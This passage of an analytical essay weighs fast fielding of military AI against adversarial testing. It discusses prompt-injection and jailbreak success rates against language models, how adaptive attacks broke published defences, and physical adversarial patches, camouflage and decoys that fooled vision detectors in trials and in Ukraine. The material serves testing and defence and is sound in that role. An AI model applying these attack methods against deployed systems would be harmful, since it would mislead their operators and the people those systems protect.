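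Google's researchers switched off the filters that normally surround its models, so customers would have more protection than the table suggests. Even without the filters, Gemini 4 Argon would have earned a perfect score if the researchers had tested it against only the weaker attacker. An attacker became much more dangerous when it learned from its successes. When Gemini 4 Argon, as the attacker, started with no list of methods and added each one that worked, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance fell from 35% to 5%. A rival that records what works during a long contest would have the same advantage.

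How often a model is fooled also depends on what the attacker wants. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared attacks that pursue a fixed goal with attacks that nudge the model towards a slightly wrong version of its existing job. With three tries on one standard set of tasks, the fixed-goal attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Sol about 2% of the time and the nudges 32%. In military use, a nudge might make an assistant file the right report with the wrong grid reference, an error a busy officer could easily miss.

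### Hegseth's claim about newer models

Hegseth wrote in the Department of War's January 2026 memorandum that leading models were becoming "smarter and more robust every day". If so, fielding each new model quickly would itself be a defence.

The Gemini results largely support his view for one company, as each newer model in the table resisted the strongest attacker better than the one before. OpenAI likewise describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, in which users try to get round a model's restrictions. The table also gives a good reason to replace models quickly, since Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 73% of the time against a copy of itself but 34% against Gemini 4 Argon. A model held back for a year of testing would stay the same while its attackers improved.

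But more capable models aren't always more robust. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash do well on standard tests of ability, yet attacks on them succeeded in 99 of 100 scenarios. Better resistance to one kind of attack also may not extend to another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported low failure rates when attackers typed instructions directly to GPT-5.6 and higher rates when the instructions arrived through tools and outside content.

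Anthropic's own figures are the most awkward for Hegseth. Anthropic tested three models against 1,804 attacks that people had devised in earlier competitions. The newest, Fable 5.1, looked safest: an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 tries was 1.0%, compared with 4.8% against Claude Opus 5 and 6.5% against Fable 5. Anthropic then used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, on 40 programming scenarios with 200 tries at each. Shade succeeded at least once in 31 scenarios against both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, in 27 against Opus 5, and in only 7 against the earlier Claude Sonnet 5.

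Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 against the known attacks but worse against Shade, so a buyer's choice between them would have depended on which test the buyer looked at. Shade had practised on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models, which makes it a tougher opponent than most real attackers and may make it better suited to attacking some models than others. For that reason, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which also used Shade, advises caution in comparing different companies' models.

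Shade's success also varied by task. About 9% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 worked, but none worked in nine of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same 9% chance, 200 tries per scenario would almost certainly have broken all 40.

Hegseth's rule that troops should have the newest model within 30 days would therefore usually give them a more robust model, but sometimes a less robust one, so he is wrong to treat newer models as dependably better. Testing with automated attacks like Shade's could probably show within those 30 days whether a new model is more or less robust than the one it replaces.

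### Defences and their costs

The standard defence for image models is adversarial training, in which engineers create misleading pictures while the model is learning and teach it the right answers. This training makes the model less accurate on ordinary pictures. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2018) reported that accuracy on a standard set of small photographs fell from about 95% to 87%. Under attack, the adversarially trained model was right 46% of the time, while the ordinary one was almost always wrong.

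Whether hardening is worthwhile depends on the share of pictures, p, that the enemy controls. Suppose the ordinary model is wrong on 5% of normal pictures and all attacked ones. Its overall error rate is 5% × (1 − p) + 100% × p, while the hardened model's is 13% × (1 − p) + 54% × p. The two are equal when p is about 15%. Below that, hardening does more harm than good if all mistakes are equally serious. The ordinary model is better against an opponent who lacks the means to attack it, so here the right choice depends on the rival's skill.

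The trade-off between accuracy on ordinary pictures and accuracy under attack has improved. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) reports about 94% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 74% under attack, achieved with far more computing power. The model still misread roughly a quarter of attacked pictures on a simple task with ten categories. The protection also applies only to changes of the size that the engineers trained for, and a sticker is a different kind of change.

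Many other defences looked better than this until someone attacked them properly. Gupta and colleagues recall that stronger attacks in 2017 showed that several early defences were illusory. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine new defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven relied on hiding the information that attackers normally use to guide their search, and the researchers broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

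The same pattern has appeared with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested twelve published defences. Kurakin and colleagues recount that the defences had held attacks to a success rate of nearly zero, and that attackers who adapted to them raised it to over 90%. The designers had mostly tested against a fixed list of old attacks, much as the designers of the Hs 293 guided bomb had prepared for an enemy who would search for the right radio channel. Tests against old attacks alone show very little about how a defence will hold against attacks designed to beat it.

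Training a language model to ignore hidden instructions seems to reduce its ordinary ability only slightly. IT Brief New Zealand reported in May 2025 that Google had found that training Gemini 2.5 in this way reduced successful attacks without substantially affecting its normal work. Adding detectors that inspect incoming text for hidden instructions reduced the number of scenarios in which Shade broke Fable 5.1 from 31 of the 40 to 18.

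Engineers can also limit what an AI agent can do with text from outsiders, so that some attacks fail even when they fool the model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, describes such a system. It completed 77% of a standard set of tasks with its security guarantees in force, against 84% for an unprotected system. Armed forces may accept this lower completion rate because the protection doesn't depend on predicting how an enemy will word an attack. It can't prevent every harm, though, since an assistant with no power to send messages can still write a misleading summary.

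Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on." This is an argument for testing a system with regular attacks throughout its life, rather than expecting one long test before fielding to be enough.

### The laboratory attacker's advantages

Laboratory attackers usually have advantages that a wartime enemy is unlikely to have. They know which model they face, can try hundreds or thousands of times, and learn at once whether each try worked. Anthropic notes that real attackers typically don't know the details of their target and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. In Google's test, hiding Gemini 4 Argon's written reasoning from a weaker attacker raised the model's resistance from 92% to 100%.

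A publicly released model removes some of these obstacles, since a rival can practise attacks on it privately and then use only the one that works best. The military version may have different instructions, filters and tools, and no published experiment shows how well a practised attack would work despite those differences. A state could also spend far more than any university on developing attacks. The published success rates could therefore overstate or understate how often attacks would succeed in a contest with China.

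Some scores are distorted by how the experiment was run. In *INFUSE* (2026), about 20% of hidden-instruction attacks succeeded across many models, but only 3% appeared to succeed against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness, because a spending limit had cut the model's runs short.

An attack's success rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer, not the consequences. A detector that misses a lorry in one photograph may find it in the next frame of video, or a second sensor may detect its heat. An analyst may know that the lorry was there an hour ago. Experiments on a single model leave out all of these, so they can't give a value for L, the loss that a successful attack would cause. They also mostly use street scenes, household objects and office software. Models that detect military vehicles from the air are trained on different images, often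 infrared ones, and their owners seldom publish how they fail.

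## Outdoor trials: whether laboratory attacks work in battlefield conditions

An attacker who edits an image file in a laboratory can change every pixel. On a battlefield, an enemy can change only the scene, and distance, glare, dust and viewing angle then alter how any added pattern appears in the image. If most attacks fail under these conditions, the argument that enemy exploitation is a reason for more testing loses its most plentiful evidence.

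Zhang and colleagues made this objection in their 2022 RAND study and tested it more thoroughly than anyone before them. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the American military than academic research implies. In their scenario, one side looks for a valuable enemy vehicle with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted radio traffic. AI sorts the data, and people check whatever it detects. The researchers assumed that the enemy couldn't get into the searcher's computers, partly because an intruder could do worse things than alter pictures.

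### RAND's tests with pictures and a Jeep

The researchers first measured how much an attacker needs to know. They trained a simple model to sort small photographs into ten categories, then attacked it while varying how much the attacker knew.

| What the attacker had | Model's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| An exact copy of the model | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
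| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would be 10% accurate. An attacker who had to collect pictures and guess the model's design did nearly as much damage as one with a perfect copy of the model. RAND sensibly advises the Pentagon to keep its models and training data secret, but in this experiment secrecy preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. The researchers warn that the photographs may have been so alike that a substitute model was unusually easy to build. The attacker could also change every pixel in each picture, which is impossible outdoors.

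For the outdoor trial, a drone flying at up to 400 feet filmed a Jeep driving through scrub and desert. The researchers printed patches designed with full knowledge of the three models they wanted to fool. In a digital test, the patches cut detection to nearly zero. On the real Jeep, they caused some errors at low altitude, such as the models detecting the Jeep as two separate objects at 100 feet. Above about 100 feet, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern, although the models could still detect the Jeep.

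As a vehicle gets smaller in an image, its outline stays recognizable longer than the fine pattern of a patch on its roof, which gives the searching side a lasting advantage. RAND estimates that patches would have to be at least the size of a football field to work against distant surveillance aircraft, so only fixed sites could use them.

The 100-foot limit applies to one camera, because the patch's effect depends on how many pixels the vehicle covers. A long lens that makes a distant Jeep look as large as one 80 feet away would presumably make the patch effective again. A small attack drone also has to come close to its target, although it might lock on before the patch takes effect. The trial was also limited because two of the three models had been trained on satellite pictures of towns, and one of these often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch.

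### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues argue that even a nearly perfect patch would not hide a moving vehicle from a video camera. If the patch fooled the model in 99% of frames, the model would still detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds in video shot at 30 frames a second. A good tracking program could link those detections and follow the vehicle.

The estimate assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, as the researchers say in a note. But consecutive frames of video are almost identical, so a patch that fools the model in one frame will probably fool it in the next. If frames were independent, a vehicle would have a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance of going undetected for ten seconds, or about 5%. If the patch instead works on either all or none of the 30 frames in each second, that chance rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and the first detection takes 100 seconds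 on average. If neither the camera nor the vehicle moves, the patch might work for hours.

Linked errors also have a disadvantage for the vehicle, because when the patch fails, it fails for a whole second, which gives a tracking program much more to work with than a single frame. A 99% success rate is also very high. At 70%, a vehicle would stay hidden for ten seconds only about 3% of the time, even with linked errors. RAND's conclusion therefore seems right for a drone that circles its target, but doubtful for a camera on a mast that always sees the same road from the same angle.

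### Printed patterns since 2022

A more recent trial used a camera of that kind, fixed in place and looking down on a side street. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, stuck printed patches on the roofs of real cars below it. Their detector gives a confidence score from 0 to 1 and normally reports a car when the score is above 0.5.

| Detector | Average score without a patch | Average score with a printed patch |
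|---|---|---|
| General model for aerial pictures | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| The same model with extra training on 780 pictures of the street | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| The same model trained with the new defence | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The printed patch worked about as well as the digital version. The researchers designed it against the general model, but it also fooled the model with extra training. That model made almost no mistakes on ordinary pictures, so it would have passed tests that didn't include attacks.

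To build the defence, the researchers blacked out everything around the cars in the training pictures and pasted random patches onto the cars, so that the model learned to rely on the car itself. This required no extra labelled pictures. In digital tests, attackers who knew about the defence could still push the score down to 0.48, just below the reporting threshold. The defended model also did worse on fast-moving toy cars that blurred in the picture. Without a patch, it averaged only 0.65 on these, compared with 0.95 for the model that had only the extra training. A commander choosing between the two models would want to know both figures.

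The large difference in conditions probably explains why RAND's patches failed and these succeeded. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) measured how much conditions matter. They complain that researchers often judge a patch from one favourable view, or paste it digitally into other pictures, and so never learn where it stops working. They attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 300 photographs of each from different positions.

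The patches produced the intended wrong answer in 45% of the photographs. From less than a metre away, they worked 63% of the time when viewed almost straight on, but only 0.2% of the time from more than 45 degrees to the side. Between one and three metres, however, they worked best at steep angles. Beyond three metres, the rate was 20–25%. Forcing a particular wrong answer is harder than hiding an object, so these rates may understate how well a hiding patch could work.

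These findings are a warning to testers as well as attackers. When Yuan and Zhang imitated the close, steep views by pasting a distorted image of the patch into a picture, they predicted a success rate of 60%, but the real rate was 0.2%. A test team that relied on pasted images could delay a good system because of an attack that would hardly ever work.

An attack that covers the whole vehicle is less sensitive to changes in viewing angle. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Harbin Institute of Technology in China wrapped a 1:18-scale model car in printed film and photographed it from various angles and distances. The film pushed detectors' confidence below 50% in about 66–73% of cases, roughly ten percentage points less often than in simulation. It worked at least as well on detectors the researchers had not used to design it as on those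 they had.

The researchers used a model car about a foot long, which is a poor substitute for a muddy lorry, and did not test whether a human observer would notice the pattern. Still, they solved a problem that others had not. With US Air Force funding, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, tested patches on life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, two to nine metres from the camera. The patches generally became less effective with distance, though not steadily. The team also tried them on unfamiliar detectors in the physical world, but wrote that the results "were not good enough to be reported".

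Bagley and colleagues designed their patches against a single detector, whereas Liu and colleagues used four, chosen because they responded to different features of a picture. In simulation, the Harbin camouflage transferred better as the number of detectors rose from two to four, and a fifth added little. Skill therefore appears to matter outdoors, which supports the claim that a capable rival is more likely to exploit a flaw. It also means RAND's failure with the Jeep reflects the methods of its time as well as the difficulty of the problem.

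The published successes probably overstate how well the attacks work. Zhang and colleagues couldn't reproduce some of the attacks they had read about and suspected that other researchers had picked their best examples. None of the trials described here used a real military vehicle or a thermal camera, so their success rates may not hold on a battlefield.

### Hiding a target and inventing one

In their RAND study, Zhang and colleagues examined only hiding and left decoys for later work, citing limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference. Their reassuring conclusion therefore does not cover decoys, which the Red commander said had fooled Blue's AI-assisted targeting at Zhurihe.

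Making a system detect a false target may be easier than hiding a real one. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) examined road-sign recognition systems in commercial cars. Once the camera detects a sign, these systems can remember it as the car drives on. An attacker hiding a sign must therefore prevent detection along the car's whole approach, while one trying to make the car register a false sign needs to succeed only once.

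Suppose the approach has ten stretches, and success in each is independent of the others. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time on each stretch hides it for the whole approach only 35% of the time. A false sign that fools the system 10% of the time on each stretch gets into its memory 65% of the time. Independence is as doubtful here as it was for video frames, and if the stretches are closely linked, both results will be much closer to the single-stretch rates.

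Military tracking programs face a similar trade-off. RAND recommends software that keeps a record of earlier detections, so that it doesn't lose a vehicle that disappears for a few frames. That record could also make the software keep tracking a false target. A team that tests only whether the software still finds hidden vehicles would miss this risk.

In RAND's scenario people check every detection, so decoys must either fool them too or be too numerous to check. If analysts can examine 60 detections an hour and the enemy produces 600 false ones, a real launcher could go unchecked for ten hours. Zhang and colleagues recognise this danger and expect that the analysts might end up ignoring the AI. They also point out that the searcher can retrain the model on decoys, but this helps only if somebody has worked out which detections were false. The war in Ukraine offers better evidence of how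 quickly armies do that.

### Simple tricks

In RAND's tests, an enemy often didn't need a calculated attack, because cruder methods worked better. The researchers tried to stop a program from recognising the voices of 100 Mandarin speakers in recordings. The calculated attack added faint static that people can't hear. The cruder methods were adding white noise, lowering the volume and slightly lowering the sampling rate, the number of measurements per second in a digital recording.

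| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Calculated static | 70% |
| White noise | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Cutting the sampling rate by 10% greatly damaged speaker recognition, although listeners couldn't hear the difference. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the calculated attack's inventors had designed it to fool transcription programs, not speaker recognition. But when RAND sent recordings over a real radio, ordinary static stopped the transcription program from working properly, with or without an attack. An enemy would gain nothing from a subtle attack on a program that fails in normal radio noise.

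Engineers who know about the lower sampling rate can also counter it easily, by training the program on recordings at many rates or converting every recording to the lowest one. Retraining also worked against the attack in the radar test. The researchers simulated placing a foot-wide metal reflector, which shows up as a bright spot on radar images, on each vehicle. The model's combined score for finding and identifying vehicles fell from 57 to 32 out of 100, then rose to 56 after the researchers retrained it on images with reflectors.

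The radar result gives the speed argument some support, because retraining restored nearly all the lost performance. But the researchers knew exactly what had gone wrong. In war, analysts might notice bright reflectors, but they would not notice a barely altered recording. Simple tests revealed both weaknesses, so engineers could have trained the systems to handle them before fielding.

The best-known outdoor example of a simple, non-electronic trick comes from a trial in DARPA's Squad X programme, which aimed to give infantry a better picture of their surroundings. Paul Scharre describes the trial in his book *Four Battlegrounds*. According to Business Insider, Marines spent six days helping engineers train a robot to detect people. Eight Marines then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to reach it unnoticed. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard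 box, giggling, and one walked behind fir branches. Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes* reports that the robot detected none of the eight.

A human guard would have noticed Marines giggling inside a box, so the weakness was specific to the AI. After six days, the Marines knew that the robot had learned to recognise people walking upright. An enemy would usually have to learn this from a distance or from a captured machine. The story is also an anecdote about a prototype, and newer vision models might well flag a moving box as suspicious.

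Ordinary conditions can expose the same kind of weakness even without an enemy. Siva Kumar and Anderson recount in *AI SECURITY* that an experimental US Air Force system for detecting surface-to-surface missiles was about 90% accurate at first but perhaps 25% accurate in field tests. It had been trained on missiles at an oblique angle and failed on vertical ones. The Air Force never deployed the system, but if it had, an enemy who discovered this flaw could have defeated it by standing the missiles upright.

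These cases weaken the claim that China's expertise in AI is the main reason to test. An opponent who can evade a detector by hiding under a box has little need for a printed pattern that works only at certain distances and angles. But the cases strengthen the broader claim that an enemy who studies an AI system will find a way to defeat it, because simple tricks are easy to try and don't require a copy of the model.

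They also make testing look less burdensome. The Marines needed about a day to beat the robot. One day of testing carries a penalty of about 0.2 in the earlier inequality, given a capable rival (q = 0.5), a possible loss of 100 and a delay penalty of 6 a month. That day would be worthwhile if it removed only 0.4% of the risk, and it would fit easily within Hegseth's 30 days.

### Several sensors and the SABER programme

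Patches and boxes work best against a system with one kind of sensor. Zhang and colleagues expect a combination of sensors to defeat most calculated attacks, since a printed pattern that confuses a camera doesn't affect radar. They also warn that such systems can fail, citing the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had cameras, radar and a laser scanner. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software reclassified the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Extra sensors protect a system only if the software combines their data well, and testers can't establish that by trying each sensor separately.

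DARPA is now running a programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), to test complete systems. It will build a red team to attack a ground vehicle with colour cameras and a laser scanner, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The team has to consider how its attacks affect several sensors at once, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). It will also receive different amounts of information about its targets, which should show whether secrecy protects a real system better than it protected RAND's simple one.

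DARPA's own description of the programme supports part of RAND's objection. In it, DARPA acknowledges that the attacks known from research "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and concludes that the risks are largely unknown, not that they are small. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, told DARPA that researchers had not fully explored how an enemy might combine different attacks to do real harm on a battlefield. For example, a patch might fail against a drone while both its cameras are working, but succeed once smoke or heat has disabled the thermal one.

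AFCEA reported that DARPA planned four months of preparation followed by nine months with four exercises, but DARPA does not appear to have published any results. It was still adding contractors this year. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May that includes field tests. If Kitware's work runs its full term, it will end in 2028. By then, the military could have put many generations of commercial models into service under Hegseth's 30-day rule.

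## What current wars show about jamming, decoys and fast updates

DARPA is preparing its red team, but Russia and Ukraine have already spent almost five years attacking each other's guided weapons in combat. Most of the measured results are for weapons that steer by satellite and contain no AI. Drones with AI guidance have been used in large numbers only since 2025, and the evidence on them comes mainly from interviews, makers' statements and leaked trial results.

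### Satellite-guided weapons under Russian jamming

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that uses GPS to hit within about ten metres of its target. In 2014 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, judged it operationally effective and put its reliability at 97%, above the required 90%. In Ukraine, more than half of the shells hit their targets in early 2023. Within several months fewer than 10% did, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments that The Washington Post obtained in 2024. The assessors blamed Russian jamming of GPS.

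The lower figure is rough, because crews fired far fewer shells later in the period and many impacts went unobserved. But it fits the fact that gunners had largely stopped using Excalibur, though the time needed to program it was also a reason, and that Washington stopped sending it. The wartime figure is compatible with the 97% reliability score, which measures how often a shell works as designed. A working shell will still miss if it can't establish where it is.

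The JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one, surprised the Russians in February 2023, but hit rates dropped within weeks, and some bombs missed by up to three-quarters of a mile. In May, the United States and the manufacturers delivered guidance that was more resistant to jamming. Russia then stepped up its jamming, and hit rates fell to a new low in July. The rate still exceeded 60% for much of the year, so the bombs were well worth having. Outsiders could hardly follow any of this at the time. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* recounts that a Ukrainian air force spokesperson praised the bombs' accuracy in March, a month before leaked American documents revealed worries about jamming.

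Some weapons held up much better. Nearly 90% of GBU-39 small bombs dropped from aircraft hit their targets. Ukrainian officials also considered Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile less vulnerable, because it has two navigation systems besides GPS, one of which matches the terrain below to a stored map. But when engineers adapted the GBU-39 for launch from the ground, it proved ineffective, apparently in part because of jamming. The bomb's record when dropped from aircraft was therefore a poor guide to how the ground-launched version would perform.

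These weapons can't show how often an enemy would defeat AI. Engineers have long known that a stronger transmitter can drown out satellite signals, which are very faint by the time they reach the ground, but an enemy who wants to fool an AI model must first find out what that model misreads. Every Excalibur shell relied on the same signals, and this danger of common-mode failure applies to AI too. The shells also show that a high score in peacetime trials may mean little once an enemy is interfering.

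### AI guidance for the last part of the flight

Jamming often cuts the radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot just as the drone nears its target. In 2024 an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters that hit rates for manually flown drones had fallen to 30–50%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Ukraine and Russia both turned to AI largely because it lets a drone finish its attack without the link.

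NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes how this works on a drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot flies towards the target by hand, selects it on a screen and lets go of the controls after a red flash shows that the onboard computer has locked on. For up to the last 500 metres, a small neural network trained on hours of combat footage recognises the target and the computer corrects the drone's course, without a radio link that the enemy could break.

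The drone still has to get that close, and a jammer that cuts the link two kilometres out prevents the pilot from choosing a target. Both sides have therefore added navigation by camera. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), Ukrainian drones compare the roads, rivers and contours below them with stored satellite images. In Murdoch's *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (2026), a Ukrainian defence adviser warned that Russia has begun to do the same with its long-range Geran drones, using imagery from Google's maps. This navigation needs ground that the camera can see and recognise, so cloud interferes with it, and the open sea around Taiwan has no roads or rivers to compare with stored images.

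Reports agree that AI guidance helps drones hit their targets, but the figures are uncertain. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in March 2025 that AI-guided drones were three or four times as likely to hit as remote-controlled ones, according to Breaking Defense (2025). That is possible only if remote-controlled drones hit about a third of the time or less. Only about one in 200 of the drones Ukraine was buying had AI guidance, so units may also have saved them for good crews and promising targets.

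Ukraine's AI-guided drones have improved, a trend that is clearer than any single figure. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that the drones could not yet hit moving trucks. By the spring of 2026, larger drones with AI guidance were relentlessly striking supply convoys far behind the front, according to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026). In The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, one pilot said the guidance helped him hit what looked like a tank about 20 kilometres away, which he would have had no chance of reaching without it.

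Russia has its own versions. In May 2025 it announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target after an operator picks it, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that a Russian Molniya drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, and that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had chosen the target itself.

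This history is probably the best evidence for the speed argument. AI guidance was a response to Russian jamming, and a year spent perfecting it would have left pilots with drones that the jammers could stop. In the earlier inequality, the monthly loss from delay, c, was very high, partly because a war was already under way.

### Paint, tyres and wrecks

Photographs of Russian supply trucks painted in black and white stripes began to appear in late May 2026. Russian bloggers said the stripes were meant to confuse the Hornet, an American-made drone with AI guidance that Ukraine had been using since the spring. The stripes resemble the "dazzle" painting of ships in the First World War, but their target is a vision model. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas told Chapple, in *Zebra Trucks*, that the paint makes vehicles look unlike the images the model was trained on.

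Nobody has published hit rates for striped and plain trucks, so for now we have to rely on opinions, which conflict. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone commander promising to keep hitting "zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as". He had an interest in saying so, but one of the Russian bloggers also doubted that the stripes would work. Branka Marijan, a researcher quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), pointed out that paint would offer very little protection if a drone relied mainly on a thermal camera.

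Human operators also limit what the paint can achieve. The Hornet's operators can confirm or adjust a target before the attack, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026). A striped truck on a dirt road is presumably easier for a person to spot than a green one, so the paint may protect trucks from the software while making them more obvious to the operator. The paint would help Russia much more if Ukraine let drones choose targets alone, or gave each operator too many drones to watch.

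Russia had tried something similar in 2023, when crews laid car tyres across the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said a year later that many vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on top. Russian forces have also painted outlines of aircraft on the ground at their bases to draw attacks.

Destroyed vehicles can also become decoys by accident, at no extra expense to the enemy. In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), the commander of a Ukrainian crew flying the HX-2, an AI-equipped drone from the German company Helsing, said it can identify targets independently but can't tell whether one has already been destroyed. Only the pilot, who has to confirm the target, keeps the drone from attacking a burnt-out truck again.

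There is little systematic evidence about deception in the Ukraine war. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) found that only a handful of the tens of thousands of public reports on the war's lessons had explored it. The published cases show that Russia readily tries cheap changes of appearance against AI, which supports the premise that rivals invest in countermeasures, but they don't show how many drones those changes have defeated.

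### Western drones that disappointed

Helsing says that its HX-2 drone scored at or very close to 100% in military tests in Germany, the United Kingdom and Kenya before it reached the front. In Ukraine it hit its target in only five of 14 cases, or 36%, according to a Ukrainian document described in *WELT*, Militarnyi's summary of reporting by the German newspaper Die Welt. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 61%. But a drone that hit nearly every time would almost never score five out of 14, so conditions at the front must have made a large difference.

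The same article cites an earlier Bloomberg investigation, which found that only a quarter of the HX-2s in one unit's trials took off, mostly because of mechanical trouble with the catapult. According to RBC-Ukraine, Bloomberg also reported that jamming had repeatedly cut Helsing drones off from their operators and that the HX-2 lacked some of the AI functions it was supposed to have.

Helsing (2026) rejected the criticism, saying that the unit that ran the trials had asked for more than 1,000 additional drones and that the army had approved the HX-2 for use at the front. It also said it did not know of the presentation Bloomberg had relied on, and Germany's defence ministry said its leaders had not reviewed or approved it, as Kyiv Post reported. Later events lend the company some support, as demand for the HX-2 was growing among Ukrainian units by October, according to Rozouvan (2026) in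 *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*.

Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reported that the American company sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine early in the war, and that they also struggled with Russian electronic warfare. One person with direct knowledge said Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans. Anduril replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the time, and that an updated model, delivered in December 2023, had fixed the problems. Two of its Altius drones also crashed during US Air Force tests in November 2025. The company called these isolated failures among hundreds of tests, and its chief executive attributed such hostility to the company's disruption of its industry in Semafor's *Anduril CEO*.

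Headlines about these episodes tend to describe failing "AI drones", but the AI is seldom the part that failed.

| System | Reported problem | Likely source | Enemy involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excalibur and JDAM | Missed targets | Satellite navigation | Yes |
| Ghost | Disrupted flight plans | Satellite navigation, and planning around terrain | Yes |
| Altius | Two crashes in American tests | Not disclosed | No |
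| HX-2 | Most failed to take off | Catapult | No |
| HX-2 | Unstable video, lost contact with operators | Radio link | Partly |
| HX-2 | Limited ability to acquire targets | Possibly AI | Not reported |
| HX-2 | Some planned functions missing | AI not yet installed | No |

If both figures for the HX-2 applied to the same batch, so that 25% took off and 36% of those hit, nine drones in every 100 would reach their targets. Perfect AI guidance could raise that to 25 at most, while a reliable catapult would raise it to 36 without any change to the software.

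These cases provide little direct evidence that enemies are exploiting badly tested AI. It may happen more often than the reports suggest, since a misread image is harder to see than a crash. The cases are still a good reason to test a complete system with its radios, launcher and crew, because an enemy can attack whichever part is weakest.

### The update cycle, step by step

Hegseth's answer is to push updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". To do so, an army has to notice that a system has been defeated, find the cause, make a fix, check it and distribute it. In Ukraine, some of these steps have proved much harder than others.

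Misses are easier to notice in Ukraine than in most wars because reconnaissance drones film so much of the front. Near Bakhmut, a battalion commander watched by drone as every satellite-guided HIMARS rocket in a salvo missed. Even in Ukraine, many of the Excalibur impacts went unobserved.

Finding out why a weapon has become less effective can take longer than expected. Ukrainian assessors attributed Excalibur's decline to jamming, but guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that don't rely on GPS, and The Washington Post found no clear explanation. AI adds more possible causes. If a drone misses a truck painted with stripes, the paint may be the reason, but so could a dirty lens, a bad radio link or a tired pilot.

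Fixing a vision model usually means retraining it on new pictures. Humphreys says in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that any one paint scheme would have a "brief shelf life", but that the model would first need thousands of images of painted vehicles. By then the Russians could have changed the paint. Photographs of swirling patterns had appeared by 4 June, within days of the first reports of stripes. Engineers could shorten the wait by generating artificial pictures of trucks in many patterns, ideally before the enemy paints any.

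Crews can sometimes get around jamming without waiting for engineers. Ukrainians sometimes used drones to destroy known jammers before firing HIMARS, and their military command asked for older unguided rockets that jamming can't affect. Both sides also fly drones on fibre-optic cables, so there is no radio link to jam. These substitutes can restore some capability within days without new software.

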